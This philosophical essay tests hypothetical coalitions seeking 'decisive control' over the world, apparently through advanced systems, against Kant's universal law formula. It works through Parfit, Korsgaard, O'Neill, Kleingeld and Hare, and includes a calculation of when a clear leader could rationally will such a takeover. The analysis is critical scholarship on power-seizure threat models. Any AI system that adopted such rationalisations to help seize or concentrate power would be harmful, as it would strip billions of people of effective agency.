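Barbara Herman, an American Kant scholar, argues that moral judgement begins before anyone applies a test. People learn as they grow up to see situations in terms of their morally significant features, and she calls what they learn the rules of moral salience. As *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) quotes her, these rules supply the categories that "permit the formulation of maxims suitable for assessment". Someone with a decent upbringing sees that the wallet belongs to the woman and that the strawberries have no bearing on whether to take it.

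The same upbringing rules out A's founding rule. It also brings back a fact that A left out of all four rules, that billions of people will lose any effective say in how they live, whether or not they object. An ordinary person would notice this first about a takeover. A rule can be tailored by leaving out such facts as well as by adding details.

Hoesch and Sticker try to explain what makes a feature morally relevant without appealing to upbringing. They suggest that a feature is relevant if it affects our reasons for wanting something to happen. Whether we have reason to want a person to receive some benefit may depend on how badly off she is, whether others need it more, and whether she helped to create it, but it does not depend on her sex or colour. They then require a permissible maxim to mention only relevant features. They apply this even to an odd but harmless maxim of helping people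 in urgent need when it is easy to do so "and the moon orbits the earth". A person who adopted that maxim would have made her kindness depend on an arbitrary fact, which casts doubt on how deep her kindness is.

On this account, the length of a lead is relevant if a longer lead means fewer deaths, but the three-month threshold needs its own defence. A should be able to show why the threshold is three months rather than two or five, using evidence that does not depend on how far ahead A is.

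The doctrine rule survives again. Happiness obviously affects our reasons for wanting things to happen, but B and C could accept that and still hold that something else matters as much. If the coalitions rely on their upbringings instead, members of B may have learned to look first at whether people obey God's law, and members of C at what happens to forests and animals.

Timmons quotes Richard Hare, the twentieth-century Oxford philosopher whose universalizing test is close to Kant's, as warning that it is a mistake to expect a morally neutral process for picking out relevant features. To call a feature relevant is to say that it is a reason for or against some moral judgement, and that means relying on a moral principle. So if A and B disagree about what is relevant, telling them to include everything relevant in their rules only leads them to restate their disagreement.

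### Names and disguised names

Some features can be ruled out without that dispute. Many philosophers, including Hare, hold that a moral principle may not contain proper names. Timmons says that if it was right for Timmons to do something, that is not because Timmons was the one who did it. The ban also covers words such as "we" and "here", which refer to different people and places depending on who uses them. It rules out a maxim containing a name even when a gang sincerely acts on it, which asking about real motives could not do.

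As it stands, the ban does little against the founding rule. It excludes "this city", but A can substitute the city's latitude, rainfall and number of bridges. Every word is then general, but the rule still fits only one group. Banning all long and complicated rules wouldn't help either. Tomasik quotes Hare's complaint that Kant seems to have thought maxims had to be very simple. Someone who could choose only between "Always preserve human life" and "Destroy human life whenever you please" would probably pick the first. But most of us would prefer something in between, such as "Preserve people's lives when that is in their interests", which is just as universal.

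Marcus Singer, an American philosopher of the same period, found a better way to deal with disguised names. He argued that everyone has some name, so if having a particular name were an excuse, everyone could excuse himself in the same way. This objection also applies to A's founding story. B can write a rule favouring whichever group was founded by forty priests beside a certain river, and C can write one favouring whichever group began by defending a certain wood. A's only reason to prefer its own rule is that the rule is A's. The objection applies to thresholds too, since B may have the most members and C the longest record of keeping its promises, and either could make its advantage a qualification for ruling the world.

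Forschler's *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”* states the principle behind this. If certain conditions justify an act when I do it, they must justify the same act when anyone else does it in those conditions. Forschler thinks Kant replaced this requirement with a quite different one in the universal law formula, but the more modest requirement is enough here. Suppose nine other engineers in the same city had founded a movement to impose B's religious law. If A's members meant what their founding rule says, they would have to accept a takeover by that movement, but they would not accept it.

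The doctrine rule also holds up here. "Whoever aims at the greatest possible happiness" contains no name, open or disguised, and any group could come to fit it. If C's members adopted A's view and then pulled ahead, sincere members of A would willingly stand aside.

### Sneddon's appeal to humanity

Sneddon finds the existing replies to maxim-fiddling unsatisfactory. He thinks a Kantian can do better by combining the universal law formula with the humanity formula, Kant's principle about treating people as ends. He also draws attention to the neglected Kantian idea of an offence against morality itself. Maxim-fiddling seems to be a good candidate for such an offence, because someone who designs a rule to pass the test has already decided what to do and treats the test as a formality.

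Timmons, writing before Sneddon, gave the humanity formula a more definite role. On his reading, an act is ultimately right or wrong because of how it affects people's capacity to reason and set their own goals, so a maxim ought to mention these effects. Kant's catalogue of duties shows which effects these are, because words such as "lying", "malice" and "servility" each name a kind of act that damages this capacity. The universal law formula is then a procedure for finding out whether an act is wrong.

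This reply reaches the doctrine rule, because a takeover has the same effect on people's freedom to run their own lives however A describes it. A would have to include that effect in its maxim, and could no longer present its plan as only the pursuit of happiness. But the argument now depends mostly on the humanity formula rather than the universal law formula, and the humanity formula has troubles of its own. Parfit thinks that Kant was right to insist on respect for everyone, but that the demand is too vague to settle difficult questions. Kant believed that it forbids lying to a would-be murderer and ending one's life to escape suffering, and few people now agree with him about the lie. C could claim that keeping human beings as they are is the truest respect for humanity. A might try to claim that its plan respects humanity too, but this would be harder because it is willing to replace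 human beings with digital minds.

A simpler way to deal with the doctrine rule is to ask A's members why it names their doctrine. They will say that the doctrine is correct. If we put that reason in place of the doctrine, the rule turns back into the truth maxim, with A's answer already filled in. B's members would give the same reason for a rule that favoured whoever lives by the religious law. A coalition that sincerely acts on its own doctrine is therefore not cheating, but it has not found a new rule either. It still faces the difficulty Bayle described, because each side will fill in its own answer.

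### When the rule is too broad

A critic wary of tailored maxims may make the opposite mistake and state a maxim so broadly that it condemns innocent acts. Suppose the critic says that A's real maxim is "Do whatever will make the world happiest, no matter what". Nobody could sensibly will this as a universal law, since other people might then kill them to cheer up a crowd. But A's members also act on this maxim when they pay for a children's hospital, which is not wrong.

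Parfit calls this the mixed maxims objection. A mixed maxim is one that is sometimes wrong and sometimes right to act on. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever would be best for himself. The egoist cannot rationally will that everyone share his policy, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. Kant's formula therefore seems to imply that he acts wrongly even when he keeps a promise because it pays to keep it, or saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit raises the same objection about Kant's own maxim, "Never lie". He thinks Kant could not rationally have willed that nobody ever lie, even to keep a murderer from finding his victim. If so, the formula implies that Kant acted wrongly every time he told the truth on that maxim. Parfit thinks Kant confused maxims that are not always right to act on with maxims that are never right to act on.

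Parfit's remedy is to test what people are intentionally doing instead of their policies. The description of an act should include what the person means it to achieve and the other morally relevant effects they foresee. The egoist is intentionally saving a child, which everyone could will that people do, and it makes no difference that he wants a reward. For Coalition A, the remedy separates the hospital from the takeover. It also excludes the founding story, since the city where A began is neither something the members are trying to achieve nor an effect they foresee. It includes the fact that everyone who objects will be powerless, because the members foresee that. Parfit still needs an account of which effects are morally relevant, so he has not fully escaped Anscombe's complaint.

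In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) rejects other recent replies to Parfit and develops his own from remarks in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*. In a later article, *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types*, he describes a way to deal with people who hold one maxim because of another. For example, a person might adopt the maxim of saving drowning children because of a more basic maxim of getting rich. On this approach, the maxim nearest to the act, saving children, determines whether the rescue is permissible, while the more basic maxim determines whether it was permissible to adopt the nearer one. The rescue is then right, although the egoist came to it in the wrong way.

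Hoesch and Sticker defend a simpler answer, taken from two other Kantians, Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm. An act is permissible if someone *could* do it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist's rescue is permissible because a kind person could have done the same thing. On its own, this answer would again allow every tailored maxim, since Parfit could always invent a rule narrow enough to excuse a given act. Hoesch and Sticker therefore also require that the maxim mention only relevant features. It need not mention all of them, because a maxim that did would describe a single act rather than a policy.

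Hoesch and Sticker want to keep judging policies because policies reveal something that single acts do not. Parfit says his egoist does not act wrongly in any sense when he takes some medicine. They reply that the egoist would take it for his cold even if someone else needed it to stay alive, so something is wrong with how he acts even when nobody else needs it. They cite Herman's example of a reformed gangster who feels remorse for the person he was, including for things he could easily have done but never did. If this is right, we can criticize A's members now for a policy of seizing power at the first good opportunity, even if everything they have done so far is harmless.

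A maxim that leaves out relevant facts usually fails the universalizability test because it is too vague. Hoesch and Sticker imagine a man pointing a gun at someone, whose maxim is "I move my finger if I am in the mood to do so". If everyone acted on it, he would live in constant danger of being shot, so he cannot will that everyone do so. A's members might describe the takeover as "We switch on our system when it is ready". That sounds innocent, but the same maxim would allow B and C to switch on theirs.

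Adding a condition can often repair an over-broad maxim, and this need not be a trick. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the example "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th", which fails the universal law test although nothing is wrong with withdrawing one's savings. The article argues that suitable conditions can repair such maxims without letting bad ones through elsewhere. Hoesch and Sticker likewise repair "Make my friends happy" by adding "as long as I do not violate anyone's right to physical integrity". Their condition limits what the agent may do to other people, whereas a useful sign of a condition tailored to favour the agent is that it tends to limit which other people may do the same.

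### A checklist

The replies can be combined into a short procedure. First write the rule out in full, with the act, the circumstances and the end, and include what the act does to people who object to it. Then take these steps:

1. Remove the names, including "we", "our" and any description whose only job is to pick out one party. Where a name had a reason behind it, put the reason in its place.
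2. Swap the parties. Put your worst rival in your position, with its own values and your advantages, and ask whether you would still accept the rule.
3. Let a rival apply the rule. Assume that the rival is sincere and reads every unclear word in its own favour.
4. Drop each added condition in turn. If you would still act without it, strike it out. If you would not, ask what reason you could give for it to someone on another side.

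The named maxim is "Coalition A takes decisive control over everyone, including those who object, in order to make the world run by the correct values". Without the name, it would allow any group to take control. A's members will object that they are entitled to act because they are sure of their values. Replacing the name with that condition gives the confidence maxim, which allows any group that is sure of its values to take control. The condition belongs in the maxim because A's members would not seize power for values they doubted. But they would resist if B were the group that was sure and ready to act, and B and C, applying the rule for themselves, would each conclude that they may take control.

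The threshold rule is "Whoever is at least three months ahead of every rival takes decisive control over everyone, including those who object, so that the takeover is quick and costs few lives". It names no one. Swapping the two sides' positions puts B four months ahead. If A's members would then live under B's religious law without a fight, they accept the rule, but they have also agreed to let a race decide which values govern the world. If they would fight, they do not accept it. If B also applies the rule, both sides may claim to qualify, because A counts the months until each system is finished, whereas B counts trained staff and computing power and finds itself ahead.

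That leaves the three-month threshold. Suppose A's lead shrinks to two months and its members lower the threshold to six weeks. This would show that they were fitting the threshold to A's lead and that it was no part of their maxim, which was simply that whoever is ahead takes control. If they called off the takeover instead, the threshold would be a genuine limit on what they were willing to do, and it should be part of the rule put to the remaining tests.

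## Could every confident group seize power at once?

The confidence maxim, with its effect on objectors included, is "When we are confident that our values are correct and we have the means, we will take decisive control over everyone, including those who object, in order to make the world run by those values." In the third step of Kant's test, we check whether a coalition can coherently imagine acting on this maxim in a world where every group in its position does the same.

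The fact that three coalitions cannot all have decisive control does not by itself show that the maxim cannot be a law for everyone. Decisive control is power that no rival can resist, so if A has it, B and C do not. But if that were enough to rule out the maxim, it would also be wrong to try to win an Olympic race, since the runners cannot all win.

### Prizes that only one person can win

Parfit examined this kind of argument in his 2002 lectures, mainly in reply to O'Neill, who sometimes reads Kant as requiring that everyone could *successfully* act on a maxim. Many good maxims fail that requirement because success is difficult. Nobody thinks it wrong to try to rescue people in danger or to understand Kant's philosophy, though not everyone who tries will succeed.

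O'Neill could answer that the reason for failure matters, since one rescuer's success does not stop other rescuers from succeeding, whereas people who coerce others prevent them, at least for a time, from doing the same. Parfit replies that buying the last ticket to a performance, or taking the last free tennis court, also prevents others from doing the same for a time. If the rule forbade only successes that shut other people out for good, it would still forbid winning an Olympic gold medal, becoming a doctor (since not everyone can be one), and marrying the only person with whom somebody else could have lived happily. O'Neill might accept that winning the medal is wrong, because she takes Kant to condemn people who play games chiefly in order to win, but she could hardly accept that becoming a doctor is wrong.

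So the fact that only one coalition can have decisive control does not show that trying to get it is wrong. Any objection to the confidence maxim at this step must rest on some feature that a takeover does not share with trying to get a medal or a ticket. Kant's interpreters disagree about what a contradiction in conception is, and their readings point to different features.

### The logical and teleological readings

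On what Korsgaard calls the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act it describes becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. Kant's borrower, for instance, would be imagining himself promising to repay in a world where such promises no longer exist. Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that this reading is more faithful to Kant's text than Korsgaard's own.

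The logical reading's verdict on the coalitions depends on whether the maxim is to *take* decisive control or to *try* to take it. It is logically impossible for all three to take control, but all three could try, although the resulting world would be violent. Likewise, every runner can try to win the medal, but only one can win it. The logical reading therefore treats the takeover and the medal alike, whichever version of the maxim we choose.

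Korsgaard's main objection to the logical reading is that it cannot deal with violence. Promising is a practice that exists only while people generally follow its rules, so universal cheating can end it. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however many people do it. Traditional coups fall between the two, because the plotters need soldiers who habitually obey orders. A coalition that uses machines instead of soldiers does not need that habit, so its takeover is closer to killing than to promising.

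Korsgaard also discusses a teleological reading, which she associates especially with H. J. Paton. On Paton's version, we ask whether the maxim could be a law in a world where human purposes fit together harmoniously. The coalitions' purposes do not fit together. But Korsgaard objects that an agent need not care about this harmony. Paton has to assume that trust between borrowers and lenders is essential to the harmony in order to condemn the lying promise. Condemning the takeover would likewise require assuming that shared government is essential to it, which A's members deny.

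### Korsgaard's practical contradiction

Korsgaard argues instead that a wrongful maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. To test a maxim, we imagine that the proposed act is the standard way to achieve its purpose and ask whether it would still work. The test rules out acts "whose efficacy in achieving their purposes depends upon their being exceptional". Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it. The borrower wills a law that would make his own means useless, so he wills the frustration of his own end.

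Because this reading concerns a maxim's purpose, it does not condemn a maxim just because universal action on it would remove the need for it. F. H. Bradley, a nineteenth-century British philosopher, objected that "Succour the poor" contradicts itself, since if everyone acted on it there would be no poor to succour. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that better.

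Violence is a harder case for her, and she approaches it through an example she admits is silly. You are second in line for a job and think of murdering the candidate ahead of you. If everyone did such things, killing him would still work, in the sense that he would be dead. But you would then be the next victim of anyone who wanted your job, and wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. She takes this point from Mill, who called security something no human being can do without. She also compares violence to cheating on an entrance exam, which works only because the college uses the exam to find able students. If everyone cheated, the college would choose its students some other way, so cheating could never be the standard method of admission because it depends on another method.

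This gives a plausible account of fair competition, in which fairness depends on the method and not on the prize. If every runner trains hard, training hard is still how people win medals, although each runner's chances are lower. Similarly, studying is still the way to become a doctor however many people study. But if runners routinely drugged their rivals' water, they would all bring their own bottles and guard them, so drugging would no longer be a reliable way to win.

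### Equals and a clear leader

Suppose that A, B and C will all finish their systems in the same week. If B and C held back, A's takeover would almost certainly succeed. But if all three act on the confidence maxim, and everyone knows it, A's chance is at most one in three, since the coalitions are evenly matched, and a rival is twice as likely to win as A is. One coalition may take control first, but they may also block each other, so that nobody gets decisive control, or fight until there is little left worth governing. Each coalition can foresee this, so each has a reason to move earlier, with a less tested system. Taking control would no longer be a reliable way to make the world run by one's own values.

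That is close to a practical contradiction, but the borrower has no chance of success, while A still has up to one chance in three. Parfit raises this kind of objection to Kant, who claims that if everyone accepted the maxim of making lying promises, *no one* could succeed. By that standard, the maxim of killing, injuring and coercing others whenever it benefits oneself would pass, since some killers would still benefit. If the standard is that *everyone* must be able to succeed, almost every important maxim fails, good or bad. Parfit also tries an intermediate version, on which acting on a maxim is wrong if universal adoption would greatly reduce the number of people who could succeed. On that version, the Romantic poets who wanted to be the only human being in some wilderness acted wrongly, and so do people who buy only second-hand books. The fall in A's chances therefore cannot be what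 makes the takeover wrong.

The practical reading also condemns some maxims that one person may innocently follow, though it would clearly be disastrous if everyone adopted them. Parfit's best example is a maxim of staying childless to devote oneself more to humanity's future. If everyone did this, humanity would have no future to work for, but someone who does it in the actual world, where plenty of other people have children, does nothing wrong.

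Now suppose A is four months ahead of B and seven ahead of C. If each coalition acts as soon as it has the means, A acts first, and B and C never get the means. The maxim applies only to groups that have the means, so every group it applies to has acted on it, and this has not hindered A's purpose. But because everyone knows the rule, B, C and the world's governments would expect A's attempt and could cut off its electricity, arrest its members or join forces against it. If those measures would stop A, it was not a clear leader. Otherwise, A succeeds in the world of the universalized maxim just as it does in ours, and there is no practical contradiction.

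Korsgaard's point about security doesn't close this gap. Someone who murders to get a job has to fear the next applicant, but decisive control is by definition power that no rival can take away. Her argument therefore works against ordinary violence but not against decisive control. Bayle's reciprocity argument had a similar gap, since it did not apply to a true church that was the strongest everywhere.

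Whoever holds decisive control might still face a threat from within. The confidence maxim applies to any confident group with the means to seize power, including one inside Coalition A. If three of A's nine engineers became convinced of a different version of the doctrine and had access to the system, then under the maxim they should take it from the other six. A's victory would be secure only if one person commanded the system or if nobody with access to it ever came to disagree. But this is a problem of A's internal organization, and a careful dictator could solve it.

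*Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* raises a further objection, that the practical reading can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The reading condemns murder for gain because murderers could not keep their gains if everyone did the same, which seems to misrepresent what is wrong with murder. Likewise, people who lost all say in how they lived would have a complaint against A whether or not A could keep its power.

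### The tyrant and his bodyguards

A defender of the practical reading could argue, without appealing to odds or security, that A takes unfair advantage of other people. A can seize power easily because B and C have held back, perhaps because they think seizing power is wrong. Parfit agrees that this idea is attractive. Lying promises do seem wrong because they "exploit the conscientious self-restraint of others" in a way that would destroy a valuable practice if everyone did it. But he thinks the idea seems more plausible than it is, because we usually test it on acts we already know are wrong.

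Parfit therefore imagines a tyrant who is waging an unjust war. Most citizens believe, as Kant did, that nobody should ever try to overthrow an established government. The tyrant's bodyguards know this and have grown careless, so one citizen is able to kill him and end the war. If everyone believed that such killings were permissible, the guards would be alert and no attempt could succeed, so by the test the killing is wrong. Parfit thinks this is plainly mistaken, since a German who killed Hitler during the war would have acted rightly. He adds that even if tyrannicide were always wrong, it could not be wrong because it would fail if everyone approved of it.

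His second example is deliberately similar to Kant's lying promise. A German civilian lies to the police to help Jews escape, and the police believe her because most people think lying to the police is wrong. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would believe nobody. Her lie succeeds for the same reason as the borrower's and differs only in its purpose.

Korsgaard's answer to Bradley suggests a possible reply. If everyone were ready to kill rulers who waged unjust wars, perhaps no ruler would dare to wage one, and the assassin's purpose would be achieved without any killing. That may be true of some tyrants, but others would hire more guards. The reply does not help the civilian, since the police could disbelieve everyone and carry on with the deportations. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least plausible where other people have already introduced evil into the situation.

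The tyrannicide example matters more for the coalitions than the medal example does. Seeking a prize that only one person can win can be innocent, and this fits the practical reading if we look at the method used to win it. But the assassin uses the very method that is wrong on that reading. A's members will say that they resemble the assassin, because they too are using other people's restraint to bring about something of great value. Pointing out that their plan would fail if everyone thought as they do doesn't answer them. Any answer has to include what they would do to other people.

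### O'Neill on coercion

O'Neill's account of coercion comes closer to this. In *Consistency in action* (2012), she tests whether everyone could act on a maxim. She contrasts this with tests based on what people want done, such as the Golden Rule and Hare's test, which make right and wrong depend on people's preferences. In passages that Parfit quotes, she argues that coercion cannot be a universal principle because it undercuts the agency of its victims, who are "deliberately made unable" to act on their coercers' maxims rather than merely happening to reject them.

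Besides using the examples of the last ticket and the medal, Parfit also replies to O'Neill that two people can coerce each other if each makes a credible threat. For example, I may control your business while you control my reputation. But two people cannot have decisive control over each other, because A cannot have power over B that B cannot resist while B has the same power over A. O'Neill's argument therefore works better against the coalitions than against coercion in general.

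The last ticket doesn't defeat it either, if we take seriously what she says about agency. Someone who buys the last ticket deprives other people of a seat but leaves them as able as before to decide what to do with the evening. The runner who comes second can race again, appeal to the judges or take up chess. People under A's decisive control could not effectively oppose A on anything A cared about, and A cares about how every mind in the world lives. Wilson builds this concern into the test itself in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, where he holds that we must be able to regard our maxims as universal laws consistent with the "integrity and effective exercise of rational agency". Competing for medals and medical degrees passes this test, but the takeover appears to fail it even if A has a long lead, since the damage to other people's agency does not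 depend on whether B and C could have won.

This reason needs a limit, because some coercion is justified. Parfit points out that before anaesthetics existed, people freely agreed to let surgeons hold them down, and that most of us would vote to make everyone pay taxes. In both cases the people coerced could rationally accept it in advance, and taxpayers in a democracy can also change the law. The objection is to taking away people's agency without their agreement and with no way for them to get it back.

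The reason also cannot be absolute, since the assassin permanently ends the tyrant's agency. But it does distinguish the assassin from the coalition, which the complaint about exploiting restraint could not do. The assassin kills one man, who is using his power to destroy other people, and does not take that power for himself. A would overrule billions of people, most of whom threaten nobody. We have to look at the victims and what they have done to see this contrast, because counting how many people could succeed in acting on the maxim would not reveal it.

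### Kleingeld on willing both at once

Kant's formula tells us to act only on a maxim that we can *at the same time* will as a universal law. In *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Kleingeld (2017) says she thinks interpreters lose the point of the formula when they leave out the words "at the same time". Most of them look for the contradiction inside the imagined world where everyone acts on the maxim, but Kleingeld looks for it between the agent's willing the maxim as her own and her simultaneously willing it as a law for everyone. Her simplest example is someone who wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate. Similarly, the borrower wills to get money by a false promise and also wills a law under which nobody can.

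Some maxims produce such a conflict even though everyone could act on them. Kleingeld's example is giving one's own interests limitless priority over those of others. If that were a law, others would do the same, and in the imagined world they would succeed in subordinating my interests to theirs. I cannot will both that my interests always come first and that they always come last.

Coalition A gives limitless priority to its judgement rather than its interests, but the structure is the same. It wills that its members' convictions override those of B and C, yet if everyone adopted its maxim, B's and C's convictions would also override A's. Being four months ahead does not remove this conflict, because Kleingeld treats a maxim as a general, long-term policy. In her version of Kant's example, the maxim of the man who refuses to help others fails the test even though he needs no help at the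 time. A's policy likewise covers the years when B is ahead.

Kleingeld also argues that a player can try to win while willing that everyone else try too, provided that she uses only permitted means, such as running faster or moving her pieces more cleverly, and that her opponents consent. She may not take shortcuts or knock an opponent unconscious. Many games cannot be played unless all the players are trying to win. Hughes, in *Kantian Ethics in Competitive Contexts*, defends business competition on similar grounds, but adds the condition that competitors value it for more than winning, for instance because it makes production more efficient. Seizing power is different, because A does not need rivals the way a chess player needs an opponent who wants to win, and would be better off if B and C had never started.

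A's members might answer that the race for decisive control is also a competition, whose only rule is that the first to finish wins. But Kleingeld requires the rules themselves to be justifiable, and says one would expect Kant to oppose games that allowed players to maim or kill each other. A race that settles how everyone on earth will live, including billions who never agreed to enter, is much harder to justify than a boxing match. But this requirement is not part of the bare universalizability test, so a critic could fairly say that the argument relies partly on fairness and consent.

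Parfit's examples do not refute this account of limitless priority, because the assassin claims no general authority over anyone. They are a bigger problem for Kleingeld's reading when a universal law would make the act impossible. The German civilian's lie would fail if the police knew that everyone told such lies, just as the borrower's would fail if lenders knew, so her reading does not easily explain why only the borrower does wrong.

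Kleingeld and O'Neill each give a reason against seizing power that does not also condemn athletes and medical students, and that still applies when one coalition is far ahead. O'Neill's reason is about what a takeover does to the people it overrules. It survives Parfit's objections only as a strong presumption, since killing a tyrant can be right. Kleingeld's reason is about what A can consistently will, since she classes total subordination with the maxims that everyone could act on but no one can consistently will. If she is right, the clear leader's version of the confidence maxim passes the third step of Kant's test, and the case against it depends on the fourth.

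## Could you want your rivals to follow the same rule?

The fourth step of Kant's test is to ask whether Coalition A could rationally want a world in which every confident group with the means takes decisive control. Suppose again that all three coalitions will finish their systems in the same week. A's members want the world to run by the correct values, which they take to be their own. But in the imagined world, a rival is twice as likely to win as A is. A's members would probably spend their lives under a religious law they reject, or in a world that C has decided must stay as it is, and nobody could ever undo either outcome. They cannot rationally want that, so the confidence maxim produces a contradiction in the will.

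A resembles Kant's man who refuses to help others. He can picture a world without help but needs help for his own projects, just as A needs other people's restraint for its project. A's members may need that restraint again later. If one of them decides in ten years that the doctrine left out something important, she will want to be able to say so and change things. Under the rule, she would have to submit to whichever group was sure of itself when the systems were ready, which might be the rest of A.

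A's members cannot reject this world on the grounds that B's takeover would be wrong. Parfit points out that this would make the test circular, because we would be saying that an act is wrong because we could not will everyone to do it, and that we could not will everyone to do it because it is wrong. He also excludes the claim that it is irrational to care little about other people. As he understands Kant, a wrong act may be rational for the person who does it, even though she could not rationally want everyone to do the same. The reason for rejecting the world must therefore come from the agent's own life and purposes. Parfit usually asks whether the imagined world would be worse for the agent, and says that most of his arguments would work as well if we asked whether her aims would be harder to achieve.

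### The hotel owner

Parfit thinks Kant's formula works best on acts that many people can do, that have roughly the same effects however many people do them, and whose effects fall on people at random or in roughly equal shares. Ordinary lying, cheating and violence for gain mostly meet these conditions. Each wrongdoer gains less than his victims lose, so if everyone acted this way, he would probably lose more from other people's acts than he gained from his own.

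The formula works especially well when each act does too little harm to notice. One fishing boat that takes slightly too much does no detectable harm to anyone. Its skipper may think he is doing nothing wrong, and his act passes the Golden Rule, because he would not mind if another skipper did the same to him. But he cannot want every boat to take too much, since there would soon be no fish.

Seizing decisive control meets none of the three conditions. Very few groups could ever do it, and once one succeeds nobody else can, so the rule would apply only briefly. The effects depend on how many groups try, because one attempt might be over quickly while three might start a war. They also depend on who wins, since A, B and C would build quite different worlds. The burdens fall on everyone outside the winning coalition.

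Because of this uneven distribution, a strong actor can want its rivals to follow the same rule. Suppose A is four months ahead and certain of it. B and C would then never get the means to act on the rule, so A's members can want everyone to follow it without fearing the result. Parfit calls this difficulty the impartiality objection and later, in *On What Matters* (2011), the non-reversibility objection. A person following the Golden Rule asks "What if they did that to me?", while one following Kant's formula asks "What if everyone did that?" The second person may know that even if everyone did such things to others, nobody would do them to him.

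Parfit gives the example of a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns black people away. This man could will that every hotel owner do the same, since those around him already do and it suits him. He could also gladly will that everyone, including the people he turns away, believe this to be right. Kant always imagined a wrongdoer whose maxim was not yet a law, so that making it one would change the wrongdoer's circumstances for the worse. The hotel owner's maxim is already a law, and his privileges depend on it. Parfit allows that much else in Kant's philosophy condemns the man, but he objects that this formula does not, although Kant presented it as the supreme principle of morality.

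One might describe the act more abstractly, so that if everyone did it, others would do it to the agent. A man who treats women as inferior is treating the opposite sex as inferior, and if everyone did that, women would treat him as inferior too. Parfit answers that this achieves little where power is unequal. The rich can will that the poor give them nothing, since the poor have nothing to give. In the same way, A could accept a law under which everyone tries to overrule those who disagree with them, because B and C would try to overrule A and fail.

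Korsgaard defends the formula as a guide for ordinary life, where the usual temptation is to make an exception of oneself. Parfit replies that the rich and powerful are tempted in ordinary life to take advantage of others in exactly the ways the formula misses. A better defence is that A can never be certain of its lead. B may have a hidden system, and A adopted its policy years ago, when nobody knew who would be ahead. This uncertainty gives A some reason not to want the law. But the reason weakens as A learns more about its rivals, and it would be strange if that made ruling everybody by force less wrong. As Kant stated it, the fourth step counts against the confidence maxim when the rivals are well matched, but not when one has a clear lead.

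### Rare acts and high stakes

In *On What Matters*, Parfit raises two related objections. He illustrates the rarity objection with a strawberry thief, who can will his maxim because hardly anyone else could act on it. Describing the theft by its morally relevant features solves this problem, since many people could steal for their own amusement and the thief would not want them to. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) finds something "dialectically fishy" in this solution, because Parfit excludes beliefs about wrongness from the test but allows a judgement about which features matter morally.

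A simpler problem for the coalitions is that removing the extra details does not help. Without the city, the nine engineers and the three-month threshold, the maxim is still about taking power that nobody can resist, and almost nobody can do that. The thief had to add details to make his case rare, but a takeover is rare under any honest description. Sarkar's *Universal Law* traces Parfit's decision to drop maxims partly to this objection about rarity, but dropping them would not make takeovers any more common.

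The high stakes objection concerns wrong acts that benefit the agent enormously. Suppose a man will die today unless he steals a drug from another patient, who has only one dose and will die without it. If everyone in his position stole, he would run a small extra risk of someday losing his own medicine. That is better for him than dying today, so he can rationally will that such theft be a universal law, although what he does is close to murder.

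High stakes also threaten the verdict on well-matched rivals. Suppose A's members score outcomes by their own values, with 1 for the future they would build, 0 for a world under B or C, and *s* for a world that carries on under shared institutions. Let *w* be the chance that the three attempts end in a war that leaves nothing worth having. If each coalition is otherwise equally likely to win, A's members value a world in which everyone follows the confidence maxim at (1 − *w*)/3, and they will prefer it whenever that is more than *s*. If they put the chance of ruinous war at one in ten, it is worth 0.3. A member who thinks only a narrow range of futures is very good may put *s* far below 0.3, and so could sincerely want the rivals to follow the same rule.

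Whether this calculation is legitimate depends on what people may count when they ask what they could will. If they may count only how their own lives would go, A's members must leave out the happiness of future minds and consider their own large chance of living under a hostile regime or dying in a war. If they may also count their aims, the calculation is legitimate, and a coalition passes the test because it cares enough about its doctrine and has little enough hope of persuading people.

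### Hare's fanatic

The Golden Rule closes the hotel owner's loophole by making him imagine being the guest. Richard Hare tried to derive a version of the rule from the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he argued that a person who says "I ought to do this" accepts a principle that covers everyone in similar circumstances, whoever they are, and prescribes that people act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his example of a lender who wants to put a debtor in prison, as the law allows, but who owes money himself. The lender can easily say "I will put him in prison", but if he says "I ought to", he accepts that creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to get their money. He would then have to prescribe that his own creditor imprison him, which he is unlikely to do.

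Hare adds that the argument still works even if the lender owes nobody anything, because the lender's principle also covers the imaginary case in which he is the debtor. The same reasoning applies to a clear leader. If A's members say that they ought to take control because they are confident and able, they must also prescribe that B overrule them in any situation where B is confident and able. Their four-month lead makes such a situation unlikely, but they still have to say what they would want in it.

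Hare recognized that some people could sincerely give the awkward answer. In the ninth chapter, "Tolerance and Fanaticism", he discussed people who would sacrifice their own interests to an ideal. His best-known example is a Nazi who learns that he is of Jewish descent and agrees that he and his family should go to a concentration camp. Hare thought such people were rare, but he allowed that his argument could not persuade them. In a 1966 address at Canterbury University in New Zealand, which a newspaper reported under the title *Ideas Endangering Peace*, he distinguished them from nationalists. Nationalists disregard the interests of other countries, and can continue to do so by treating trivial differences between nations as important. Fanatics pursue an ideal at the expense of every other interest, including their own. A nationalist's rule is much like the named maxim, and Hare thought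 that anyone prepared to think could be argued out of it.

Sincere members of A may seem to be fanatics in Hare's sense, but they have accepted only the doctrine rule, "Whoever aims at the greatest possible happiness takes decisive control". One of them might say, "If I believed in B's religious law, I would be standing in the way of the best possible future, and I would want you to overrule me." He has no personal stake, but he has imagined swapping only the people, and his own doctrine is in charge in both situations.

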